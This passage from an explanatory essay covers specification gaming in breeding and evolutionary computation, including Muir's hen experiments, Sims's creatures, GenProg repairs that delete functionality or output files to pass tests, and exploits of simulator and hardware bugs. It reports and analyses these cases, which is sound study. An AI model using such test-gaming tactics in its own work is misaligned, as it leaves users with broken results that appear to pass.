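| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.0002 |

The score is an excellent guide up to about 100 trials, but it is worthless by 10,000. This abrupt case of Goodhart's law occurs even though the fitness function does not change and still scores 999 in 1,000 variants with perfect accuracy.

An evolving population does not draw its variants independently, so the real odds may be better or worse. An exploit may be so far from anything in the population that mutation never reaches it. But a partial exploit may already score slightly better than its rivals, and selection will then lead the population towards the complete one. Drift can also remove a new exploit before it spreads, but if mutation keeps producing it, one copy will eventually survive and take over.

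### Muir's hens

William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, ran the experiment most often cited to show that selecting for a quantity can reduce it. Hens in shared cages peck each other, sometimes to death, and egg farmers trimmed their beaks to limit the damage. In Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), an interview with the biologist David Sloan Wilson, Muir recalls that breeders could not tell which hen in a shared cage had laid which egg, so they moved the hens to single cages to measure them. A hen that lives alone can't harm a neighbour, so the breeders' records contained nothing about how she would behave on a farm.

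In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) selected whole families instead. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, he housed each cockerel's daughters together, nine to a cage according to Ellen and colleagues, and kept or rejected each family as a whole. He also kept an unselected control line in single cages. The selected line changed as follows.

| Yearly figures | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
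|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 living hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. The daily rate of laying rose by less than a third, while survival more than doubled. By generation 6, the selected hens in shared cages died no more often than the control hens that lived alone, whose mortality was 9.1%. Most of the improvement in survival happened by the third generation, and Muir found that speed the most surprising part of the result.

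In Wilson's more dramatic account, one line descended from the most productive hen in each cage and became so aggressive that only three of the nine birds survived in a cage he shows. A parallel line from the best cages increased its egg production by 160%, which matches the rise from 91 eggs to 237. The aggressive line is harder to match to the 1996 summary, which compares the selected line with an unselected control and mentions no line from the best hen in each cage. It is also unclear how anyone would have identified that hen, given what Muir tells Wilson about eggs in shared cages.

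Still, there is evidence that the two methods produce different birds. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel state in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (2013) that Muir's group compared individual and group selection from the same base population, and that individual selection made survival worse. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), Craig and Muir compared the group-selected line after seven generations with the control line and a commercial strain, keeping hens with untrimmed beaks 12 to a cage. Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post about the experiment, *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (2007), puts mortality at 58 weeks at 20% for the selected line, 54% for the control and 89% for the commercial hens. The commercial strain had a different ancestry, so the gap between 20% and 89% cannot all be due to the method of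 selection.

The quail experiment is a better-controlled test. Muir and his colleagues selected two lines of Japanese quail for weight at 43 days, using the same statistical method and 16 birds to a cage. In one line the cage mates were half-siblings or closer, and in the other they came from different families. Weight increased by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages but only 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones. Only the composition of the cages differed, but that changed what a bird's recorded weight measured. In a family cage, a bird with genes for aggression probably lives with aggressive relatives, which lowers its own weight.

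### Why selecting for eggs can reduce eggs

The hens fit the two-trait equation if one trait is a hen's effect on her own laying and the other is her effect on the laying of each cage mate. Her total effect on a cage of n birds is then

own effect + (n − 1) × effect on each cage mate

Suppose that a breeder chooses the best individual layers from cages of unrelated birds. Let V be the genetic variance of the hens' effects on themselves, C the covariance between that effect and the effect on a cage mate, and β the selection gradient on a hen's own laying. The effect on herself changes by βV and the effect on each neighbour by βC, so the average number of eggs changes by

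β × [V + (n − 1)C]

With V = 1, β = 0.4 and nine birds to a cage, a covariance of −0.125 is enough to cancel the gain from selection. At −0.2, the own effect rises by 0.4, but each hen loses 0.08 to each of her eight neighbours, or 0.64 in all. Egg laying would therefore fall by 0.24 each generation, even as the hens' genes for their own laying improved.

Real hens are like this in some populations but not in others. Ellen and colleagues used published estimates to predict how many days of survival one generation of selection at a standard intensity would add among crossbred hens with a strongly negative covariance.

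| Cage mates | Choosing the best hens | Choosing the best cages |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −8.1 | +10.5 |
| Half-sisters | 0.0 | +17.5 |
| Full sisters | +8.1 | +24.1 |

For purebred hens, whose estimated covariance was slightly positive, they predicted gains of 9.7 days from choosing the best unrelated hens and 9.6 from choosing the best cages. So *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* is too general when it claims that the most productive hens in a coop are also the nastiest, since this may vary from flock to flock.

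These social effects also explain a result that Muir's colleagues refused to believe. For the first few generations, the response exceeded the selection differential, which would make heritability greater than 1, an impossible value for a trait that depends only on an animal's own genes. But each hen's genes also affect all her cage mates, and with those effects included, the heritable variance can exceed the variance observed among individual birds.

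The Price equation can separate selection between cages from selection within them. If copying is exact and the cages are of equal size, then

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(cage fitness, cage average) + average over cages of Cov(w, z) within the cage

In Muir's design, the breeder keeps or rejects all the birds in a cage together, so the covariance within cages is zero (ignoring differences in how many chicks each hen has) and only differences between cages count. In Wilson's version, the breeder takes one hen from every cage, so each cage contributes equally and the covariance between cages is zero. A hen can then succeed only by laying more eggs than her cage mates, which she can do by suppressing them.

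Some readers object to calling this group selection. *Productive chickens* (2013), a blog post, points out that the cage mates were close relatives and that the researchers described the plan as *kin selection*, in which a gene spreads because it helps relatives who also carry it. The objection is fair, and relatedness clearly mattered. Muir tells Wilson that group selection with randomly formed groups doesn't work very well, although it doesn't make things worse. But a breeder who calls it kin selection would still have to judge whole families in shared cages to get Muir's birds.

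### Did the breeders get what they asked for?

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader says artificial evolution gives you exactly what your fitness function specifies, even when you don't know what that is. Another disagrees, replying, "You don't even necessarily get that." This reader argues that the breeders selected for eggs and got some, but with side effects, and fewer than if they had applied the same fitness function to groups. They could even have ended up with fewer eggs than they started with.

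The reply is right if the fitness function is just "number of eggs". The calculation above shows that breeding from the best layers can lower the number of eggs, depending on which hens share a cage and whether the breeder selects hens or cages. The original comment is right only if "what the fitness function asks for" includes all of those arrangements, which would make it the effective selection criterion. An individual hen meets that criterion by laying more than the other candidates, either because she lays more eggs herself or because she makes them lay fewer.

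Another commenter doubts that the hens show much about breeding in general, because Muir designed the experiment to bring out the effect, and cows, apples and wheat do not live in tiny cages. The commenter adds that breeders mostly ignore effects on neighbours, yet yields rise reliably every year. Ellen and colleagues agree that ordinary selection has greatly improved egg numbers in hens and growth in broilers and pigs, so although breeders could have ended up with fewer eggs, the industry did not.

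Competition also occurs outside cages. In a eucalyptus population that Ellen and colleagues include in their review, the ordinary heritability of trunk diameter was 0.34 to 0.42. When the researchers included each tree's effect on its neighbours, the heritable variance was only 5 to 8% of the total. A forester who plants seed from the trees with the thickest trunks will get trees that are good at taking light, water or nutrients from their neighbours, but the plantation will grow hardly any more wood.

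## Fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing

In many of the best-known failures in digital evolution, the evaluator worked as written, but the score left out something its designer cared about. Measuring the same thing more precisely would not have helped. Most of these stories come from Lehman and colleagues, who collected them first-hand from the researchers involved.

### Speed and height

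In 1994, Karl Sims published his work on simulated creatures. Each was a set of connected blocks with a small neural network that controlled the forces at its joints, and both the body and the network could evolve. Sims hoped the land creatures would develop limbs or snake-like movements, but he scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. They evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving forward.

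Taller creatures scored higher because they travelled farther when they fell. If the creature is modelled as a uniform pole whose foot stays in place, its centre of mass moves sideways by half the pole's height as it falls. Over ten seconds, a 2-metre pole therefore averages 0.1 metres per second, and a 20-metre pole averages 1 metre per second. A creature can fall without working joints, and every mutation that lengthens it raises the score a little, whereas a walking creature gets nowhere until several joints move in the right order.

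Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed. Tall creatures collapsed during this period and had no height left to turn into speed. The scoring formula could stay the same because the problem was when the test started. Sims also ran into errors in his physics simulator, but those were faults in the evaluator itself.

Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. According to Lehman and colleagues, this usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally, however, it produced a tall tower that didn't move, since its centre of gravity was already high.

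Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower would score almost nothing. Some of the new creatures were again extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times better than before. They had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

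The new formula measured the height of the block that was originally lowest, so a creature scored nothing for standing tall but could score well by being tall and turning upside down. Krcah could have measured the gap between the ground and whichever block was lowest at that moment. A somersault would then earn little, because the head comes down as the foot goes up. That alternative is easy to think of after seeing the somersault, but until then the original formula sounds like a good way to define a jump.

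### Tests with gaps

Programmers can write tests even when they can't write a formula for good software. *GenProg*, which Westley Weimer and others introduced in 2009, uses such tests to evolve repairs for faulty programs. It mutates and recombines a program's code, and the variants that pass more tests have more offspring.

One of GenProg's first subjects was a small web server with a security hole in the way it handled POST requests, which browsers use to send data. As Weimer recounts in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013), the researchers supplied five tests of normal behaviour, such as fetching a page, and one that exposed the hole. GenProg closed the hole by removing the server's ability to handle POST requests. After the researchers added another test of normal behaviour, GenProg produced a high-quality repair.

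MIT Lincoln Laboratory had a similar experience using GenProg to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Adding more tests again led to a better repair.

In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, but when the researchers inspected the code by hand, they found that these programs were still broken. One candidate had deleted the stored files, and without them the comparison gave every candidate a perfect score. The candidate that deleted the files therefore gained no advantage over the others, but selection could no longer favor good repairs over bad ones.

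GenProg also evolved programs that slept forever. The researchers had limited each candidate's processor time to stop infinite loops, and a sleeping program uses none. Lehman and colleagues report that in all these cases the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

Weimer suggests checking, for every test, whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. An empty program can pass any test that requires only that the program finish within ten seconds, or that its output not contain a particular bad phrase. This check would have exposed the weakness in the sorting tests. It would not have prevented the web server from losing POST, because an empty server can't deliver a page. That loss resulted from a gap in the test suite as a whole, not from a fault in any single test.

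These stories don't show how often GenProg went wrong. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) systematically re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two other repair systems. Because of experimental error, most of the patches failed even the tests that were supposed to have validated them. The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were incorrect and amounted to a single change that deleted functionality, so the web server case was fairly typical of these systems.

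A researcher can guard against this by holding back some tests. Smith, Barr and colleagues point out that the tests used to produce a patch can't reveal whether it broke something else, so they evaluated GenProg and a second tool on 998 bugs with independent tests. Independent tests help only where they cover behaviour that the original tests missed, and two sets written by the same programmer may have the same gaps.

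### A pattern in the test data

Even a well-chosen score can fail if the test data contain an accidental pattern. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune studied catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it learns something new. They evolved networks whose connections could change during their lifetimes. Each network met a series of objects several times and received a reward or punishment for eating them. The researchers reassigned which objects were poisonous in every generation so that no network could inherit that knowledge.

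Lehman and colleagues report that some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. These networks could not have been identifying the objects, yet they ate the food and left the poison. The researchers then found that they had always alternated food and poison, so a network could get every answer right by doing the opposite of last time.

Alternating worked better than learning. Suppose there are eight objects, four of them poisonous, and a network meets each one five times. An ideal learner that ignores the order still has to guess the first time it meets each object, so it can expect four mistakes and 36 correct answers out of 40. A network that simply alternates makes at most one mistake, at the start, so selection would favour it over even a perfect version of the learning the researchers wanted.

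Presenting the objects in random order fixed this by cutting the alternating network's expected score to 20 out of 40. The score still rewarded eating food and avoiding poison.

The missing connections were a useful clue, but a suspiciously simple solution can also be correct. Babak Hodjat's group evolved a program to forward one of several input signals, and the result seemed to have too few rules to do the job. The researchers suspected a fault in the score, so they tested the program on every possible case, and it passed them all. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them.

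### What the experts left out

Christian Gagné and colleagues used digital evolution on a lens-design problem. An earlier optimisation method had identified two families of designs as probably the best possible. The evolved design beat them by a factor of two and met the formal specification. However, the specification set no maximum thickness, and one of the lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

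William Punch worked with physicists who hoped to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages known as buckyballs. An evolutionary algorithm scored each arrangement using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. The algorithm found arrangements with very low energy by placing all the atoms on the same point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the model had allowed it. The physicists changed the model to keep the atoms apart, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

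Marc Schoenauer tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. His fitness function was a standard criterion in geology, based on how the waves align. Evolution produced layouts with very high scores, but an expert who looked at them saw chaotic heaps of many-sided rocks that nobody with any experience of such data would accept.

Lehman and colleagues, who report all three stories, attribute the failures to knowledge that experts have but leave out of the fitness function. The measures may have worked well enough for the experts, because people normally apply them only to candidates that already look sensible. A geologist has no reason to calculate wave alignment for a heap of polyhedra. An evolutionary algorithm scores whatever mutation produces, including arrangements nobody has checked the measure on.

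A thickness limit would have ruled out the lens, and most engineers would have added one if asked. The geologist's knowledge is harder to write down, because an expert may recognise an impossible layout at a glance without being able to list what makes it impossible. In that case, Schoenauer would have needed either a model of how rock forms or an expert who regularly checked the results.

### Why the exploit often comes first

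Loopholes are often simpler than the intended solution, and simple solutions tend to be common because they leave more of the genome free to vary. In Avida, for example, genomes are built from 26 possible instructions. If an exploit needs the right instructions at three particular positions and the intended solution needs them at eight, the exploit occurs in about 12 million (26^5) times as many genomes. Returning an empty list is nearly as simple, since a program that does so immediately can contain anything after that point.

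The more common solution usually appears first. If each new variant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the exploit and a 1 in 50,000 chance of being the intended solution, the exploit appears first in 50 cases out of 51. It may then take over the population before the intended solution appears. After that, the intended solution can reliably displace it only by leaving more offspring, and it can't score higher than an exploit that already passes every test.

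These odds again don't account for the path to a solution. Sims's creatures could easily evolve into very tall poles, even if such poles are rare among random genomes, because each increase in height raised the score.

Program repair offers some evidence that simple changes are easy to find. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness* (2015), a later version of Qi and colleagues' study, describes Kali, a system that repairs programs only by removing functionality. Kali found at least as many patches that passed the tests as GenProg or either of the other two systems, and at least as many correct patches, so deletion is sometimes the right repair. The older systems could make a wider range of changes but gained very little from it.

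The same reasoning applies to solutions that nobody would call exploits. Watson and Ficici wanted robots that reached a lamp, and the ones that spun their way there did reach it. *Embodied Evolution* (2002), by Watson, Ficici and Pollack, describes a version with eight robots in a 130 by 200 cm pen. Each robot's controller had four weights, each a whole number from −8 to 7, which gives 16^4 = 65,536 possible settings. The sensors detected only which side was brighter. In many runs, the robots converged on a looping path that always turned in the same direction but changed its radius with the light.

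There are few enough settings to count how many steer the robot each way. Each wheel's speed equals one weight when the right side is brighter and the sum of two weights when the left side is brighter. The difference between the two speeds determines which way the robot turns.

| Steering | Settings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the same way whichever side is brighter | 45,800 | 70% |
| Turns towards the brighter side | 6,580 | 10% |
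| Turns away from the brighter side | 6,580 | 10% |
| Goes straight or stands still in at least one case | 6,576 | 10% |

Looping needs the steering in the first row, and the textbook method needs the steering in the second. Only some of the settings in either row will take a robot to the lamp, so these figures aren't counts of working solutions. But about seven times as many settings give the steering for looping as for the textbook method, so random changes to the weights have more chances to produce a loop.

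Watson and colleagues suggested that looping may have evolved because it occupied a larger share of the search space, tolerated more variation, or performed better. They had also tuned a textbook controller by hand, and put the probability that evolution outperformed it at 0.935, just short of the usual 0.95 standard. Looping may have helped the evolved controllers because it can work at higher motor speeds.

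Lehman and colleagues, including Watson, state the search-space explanation much more firmly. It is probably part of the answer, but the 2002 experiment can't separate it from the effect of speed. Testing every setting for one minute each would take eight robots less than six days, and would show how many loops and how many textbook controllers work.

### Selecting on several criteria

If one number leaves out too much, the designer can use several. The simplest way to combine them is to add them up, but then she has to decide how much of one is worth how much of another. Suppose she gives three robots these invented scores for distance and for steadiness out of 10.

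| Robot | Distance | Steadiness | Sum, using metres | Sum, using feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lurching | 10 m | 2 | 12 | 34.8 |
| Walking | 8 m | 7 | 15 | 33.2 |
| Motionless | 0 m | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The walking robot wins if she measures distance in metres, and the lurching one wins if she uses feet. *Multi-objective selection* avoids this dependence on units by keeping the criteria separate. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A common method keeps every candidate that no other candidate dominates. Here it keeps all three robots, including the one that doesn't move.

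*Lexicase selection* puts the criteria in a new random order each time it picks a parent. It keeps only the candidates that do best on the first criterion, then the best of those on the second, and so on until one is left or the criteria run out. Of the robots in the table, it picks the lurching one half the time and the motionless one the other half. It never picks the walking robot, which is the best compromise. An extra criterion can therefore reward another exploit, here standing still.

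Lexicase works better with a long list of pass-or-fail tests, on which many candidates tie. Suppose an exploit passes 15 tests out of 20, while a genuine but unfinished repair passes only eight, including the five that the exploit fails. The exploit always wins on total score. In a lexicase contest between the two, the first test that only one of them passes decides the winner. There are 17 such tests and the repair passes five of them, so it becomes the parent about 29% of the time, and later mutations could then finish it.

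Experimental evidence supports both methods. *Artificial selection methods from evolutionary computing show promise for directed evolution* describes a simulation of laboratory work with microbes. Populations of digital organisms could perform up to 22 functions, and the researchers chose which whole populations would found the next ones. Lexicase and the non-dominated method generally did better than two common laboratory methods, one that keeps only the best population and one that keeps the best 10%.

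A reviewer for the journal eLife questioned how much of this was due to the selection methods. Only ten organisms from a population of up to 1,000 founded each new population. If different organisms performed different functions, some functions would probably be lost in the sampling. This favoured populations in which every organism could do many things, and may have held back the simpler methods. The reviewer still found it interesting that the other two methods seemed to overcome this disadvantage.

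Moore and Stanton also report an advantage for lexicase selection with simulated robots in *Lexicase Selection Outperforms Previous Strategies for Incremental Evolution of Virtual Creature Controllers*. They wanted behaviour that carries over to variations of a task. Selecting on a single score often fails to produce this, because a controller can do very well on one version of the task and fail on the others.

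Neither method can select for a criterion that nobody wrote into the tests. A candidate with the best possible result on every test survives every random order of tests under lexicase, and no other candidate can dominate it. If ten sorting tests each check only that the output is in order, a program that returns an empty list passes all ten. With one more test, which checks that the output contains the same numbers as the input, even GenProg's simple count of passed tests would rank a correct program higher.

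## Bugs in simulators and quirks of hardware that evolution used

A sensible score can still mislead if something goes wrong in the simulation or hardware that produces it. For example, speed through water is a fair measure of swimming only if the simulated water and bodies behave roughly like real ones. In the cases below, the designers mostly measured what they cared about, and the surprises came from software errors, missing parts or stray properties of real equipment. The software cases come from Lehman and colleagues, and Dharna and colleagues have set up a repository for new ones.

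### Free energy in simulated physics

Karl Sims, whose land creatures evolved to fall over, also evolved swimmers. Some reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. This worked because the simulator used the Euler method to calculate motion.

A simulator can't calculate motion continuously, so it advances time in small steps. The Euler method treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step and calculates the new position and velocity from them. The results are slightly wrong whenever the acceleration changes within the step, as it does when a body part swings back and forth.

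A weight on a frictionless spring shows where the extra energy comes from. Let x be its position, v its velocity, h the length of a step, and ω a number that is larger the faster the weight oscillates. The spring accelerates the weight by −ω²x, so one Euler step gives

x' = x + hv

v' = v − hω²x

The weight's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Putting in the new values gives

v'² + ω²x'² = (1 + ω²h²)(v² + ω²x²)

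A real weight would keep the same energy, but the simulated one gains a little at every step. With steps of one millisecond, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4% each second, which a little simulated drag would hide. A weight that swings ten times a second multiplies its energy by about 51 each second. Sims's swimmers were more complicated than springs, but Lehman and colleagues likewise report that the method worked well for typical motion and that errors built up when the motion was fast.

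Sims's jumping creatures benefited from a separate bug. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its parts together in a certain way, the collision code threw it into the air. After Sims patched these faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues ran into another source of free energy when they evolved soft robots made of small cells. Their simulator saved computing time by choosing the length of its steps from the number of cells. It assumed that large bodies were less stable and gave them short steps, while small bodies got long ones. Robots with only a few cells evolved, and they vibrated swiftly across the ground. The vibration worked like this:

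1. A body with few cells received a long time step.
2. Its lowest cells moved down into the ground between one step and the next, before the simulator detected a collision.
3. The simulator then applied an upward force to push them out.
4. That force gave the body energy to keep vibrating, and the cycle repeated.

On a real springy floor, a falling object uses energy to press the surface down and gets back no more than it put in. The simulated cells entered the ground without resistance and still received the push. If the push is proportional to depth, the energy it supplies grows with the square of the depth. A cell falling at one metre per second can sink up to 1 mm during a one-millisecond step and up to 10 mm during a ten-millisecond step, so the longer step can supply up to 100 times as much energy.

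Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed the way the simulator set its time step.

### Overflow, memory and an old video game

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. It should stop the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot. Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator.

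A computer often stores a number in a fixed amount of memory, and a number that is too large can roll over to zero. A 16-bit counter, for example, goes from 0 to 65,535 and then back to 0. In Feldt's simulator, an enormous braking force could overflow in this way, and the simulator then recorded a force of zero, which meant no stress on anything and a perfect score. On a real carrier, the same software would have subjected the aircraft and pilot to the enormous force. This led Feldt to propose using evolution to find bugs on purpose, and his work helped start the field of search-based software engineering.

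In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry, an evolved neural network, encoded its moves using units with an exponential response, so it could play on squares extremely far away. Networks that opened with such a move won many games because the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed.

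A program that stores every square must also use memory for the empty squares between moves. A move a million squares away along both axes needs a grid of 10^12 squares, or a terabyte at one byte per square. The opponents could have avoided the crash by storing only the occupied squares. The contest treated a crash as a forfeit, so the network's wins were valid, but they were no evidence that it could play tic-tac-toe.

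A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolution strategy to train a neural network to play the Atari game Q*bert, with the game's points as the score. The network learned to exploit two bugs. In the first, which players already knew about, the character lures an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The game awards points for the enemy's death but doesn't deduct a life, so the character can repeat the trick until the time limit of 100,000 frames. Lehman and colleagues give no score for this exploit.

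The second bug was previously unknown, even to the developers of the original game, who had worked on a different version. If the character completes the first level in a particular sequence, the game fails to move on to the next one. The platforms blink, and the character collects points as it wanders around. Exploiting this bug raised the best published score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's counter stops at 99,999, so it rolled over many times. This result would satisfy a researcher who wanted only points, but it is very weak evidence of how well the network plays the game as people know it.

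### Disabled parts that did not prevent the task

Disabling the part that a solution seems to need may not rule that solution out. Ecarlat and colleagues evolved controllers for a robot arm that moved a small box around a table. They used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate found for each of many kinds of behaviour. In one experiment they stopped the gripper from opening and closing, and expected the arm only to push the box clumsily. But some controllers struck the box in a way that forced the fingers open, and the gripper then held it firmly.

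Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated arm to a point in midair when a change to the simulator accidentally disabled the arm's main motor completely. The arm could no longer turn directly towards distant targets, and evolution took five times as long. The evolved networks moved the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot, and repeated this until the arm reached the target. Because the networks still completed the task, the final results alone might not have revealed the fault.

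Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find the fastest gait of a six-legged robot for every combination of the share of time each foot spent on the ground. They assumed that the robot could not walk if none of its feet ever touched the ground. The algorithm found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, which was a legitimate solution because the condition applied only to feet.

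### Thompson's chip

Testing candidates on real equipment avoids simulator bugs, but then every physical property of the equipment can affect the score. The best-known example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with many small logic cells that software can rewire. Thompson wanted the circuit to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, ideally by outputting a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

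The task would be trivial with a clock or external timing components, but he provided neither. The circuit had to use a corner of the chip with 100 cells, each of which passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while the input waves took about 100,000 times as long to repeat. Many people thought it couldn't be done.

Each genome's 1,800 bits set what the 100 cells did and how they connected to their neighbours. A computer loaded the genome into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage. The genome's score was the difference between the average outputs for the two tones. With 50 genomes per generation and five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

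An earlier version of this score, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed because it did not reward small improvements. The measuring equipment also responded slightly differently to the two tones, so circuits that just copied the input to the output scored above zero, and populations got stuck there. Thompson adjusted the formula until copying scored zero.

In the first generation, the best circuit put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 2,800, the only visible defect was rapid flickering with the higher tone, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. He let the run continue to generation 5,000 and then analyzed its best circuit.

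First, Thompson traced every connection that could lead to the output, which left only about half of the cells and wires. Then he held cells at fixed values to find the largest set he could freeze without changing the circuit's behaviour. That left 32 cells, some with no connected path to the output. Freezing one of the unconnected cells in the top-left corner caused stray pulses or a small delay. Freezing one in the bottom right severely damaged performance, although no other cell used its output. He suggested that these cells acted through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

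The circuit was also sensitive to temperature, because its timing depended entirely on the physical behaviour of its components. During evolution the chip's case stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. He then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At each extreme, the output for one of the two tones was wrong a small fraction of the time.

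Lehman and colleagues write that Thompson's evolved circuit exploited manufacturing peculiarities of one particular chip. Thompson's 1997 paper supports a weaker claim, because he tested the circuits on a different region of the same chip, not on a second chip. When he moved the final population to the new region, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit therefore depended on the region where it evolved and might well have failed on another chip, but the population needed little further evolution to adapt to a new region.

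As a remedy, he proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A manufacturer who needed a million identical tone detectors would have rejected the circuit, but he did not regard it as a failure, since he wanted to see what evolution could do without the restrictions engineers impose to keep designs understandable.

### A radio and a soldering iron

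Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes circuits that depended on objects outside the circuit board. Layzell built a board with programmable switches that let a computer connect ten transistors in many ways. The goal was a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal. Oscillators normally use a capacitor for timing, but he left capacitors out.

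An experiment that selected circuits for oscillating at a target frequency also rewarded strong output, even if it was just noise, because oscillation was so unlikely to arise by chance. Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, with the tracks of the printed circuit board serving as an aerial. These signals were steady enough over the two-millisecond sampling period to earn a good score.

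The researchers had anticipated interference from mains electricity, which runs at 50 Hz in Britain, so they gave no credit for matching the target to any signal at or below 60 Hz. This precaution did not prevent interference from the computers.

Even some successful oscillators had odd requirements. A few stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again if the computer reloaded them, whether or not the iron was on, as long as it set the switches in the same order. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was connected, because current flowed to ground through it.

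Bird and Layzell see a benefit as well as a nuisance in evolution's use of hardware quirks. A simulator contains only the influences its programmer put in, so they argue that a simulated circuit could not have evolved a radio receiver unless somebody had modelled radio waves. They consider this limitation an obstacle to studying how new senses evolve.

### The gap between simulation and reality

Robot designers still have good reason to use simulators. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites an experiment in which it took 65 hours to evolve a small real robot that could move around without hitting things. Simulation is faster, but the resulting controllers often work poorly on the real robot, a problem called the *reality gap*. Every simulator leaves some things out and gets others slightly wrong. Selection makes this worse, because controllers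 that benefit from the errors score higher.

An early remedy was to add random noise to the simulated sensors and motors. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* with a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. They evolved controllers for avoiding obstacles and for approaching a lamp, with five runs per task at each of three noise levels. They then ran the controllers on the real robot and scored, out of 10, how closely its behavior matched the simulated robot's. The average scores were as follows:

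| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Approaching a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the real robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double that | 6.8 | 5.4 |

One controller from the noiseless simulator circled the arena by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot's turns varied slightly, so it drifted off course and hit things. In a simulator with too much noise, one controller for seeking a lamp moved forward only when noise pushed up the readings of two sensors at the same moment. The real sensors were less noisy, so the robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the lamp.

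The ratings are subjective, and each average covers only five runs. The researchers said they had inconclusive support for the idea that noise can hide a simulator's other faults.

### Noise on what should not matter

Jakobi concluded that noise works only if it changes from one trial to the next. If every trial has the same kind of noise, a controller can learn to rely on it, as the lamp-seeker did. He asked designers to divide the simulator's features into two groups. The first contains the few features the robot needs for its task, such as how its wheels respond to the motors. The designer models these roughly and varies them slightly between trials, so controllers have to tolerate small errors. The second contains everything else, which the designer varies so much that no controller can rely on it.

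Suppose a fragile controller scores 10 when some irrelevant feature suits it and 0 when it doesn't, while a robust controller always scores 7. The fragile controller wins if the feature always suits it. If the feature suits it in only half of the trials, its average falls to 5. With two trials per test, it still beats the robust controller by luck 25% of the time. With ten trials, that falls to about 5.5%.

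Jakobi tested the method on a T-shaped maze. A Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at the junction. His simulator, about 300 lines of code, did not model the junction. It moved the robot from one straight corridor to the middle of another. This left a solid wall behind the robot where a real maze has an opening, so he randomised what the sensors detected there. He also varied the width of the corridors between 13 and 23 cm. On the real robot, the evolved controller succeeded in all 60 trials, including 20 in a corridor only 11 cm wide.

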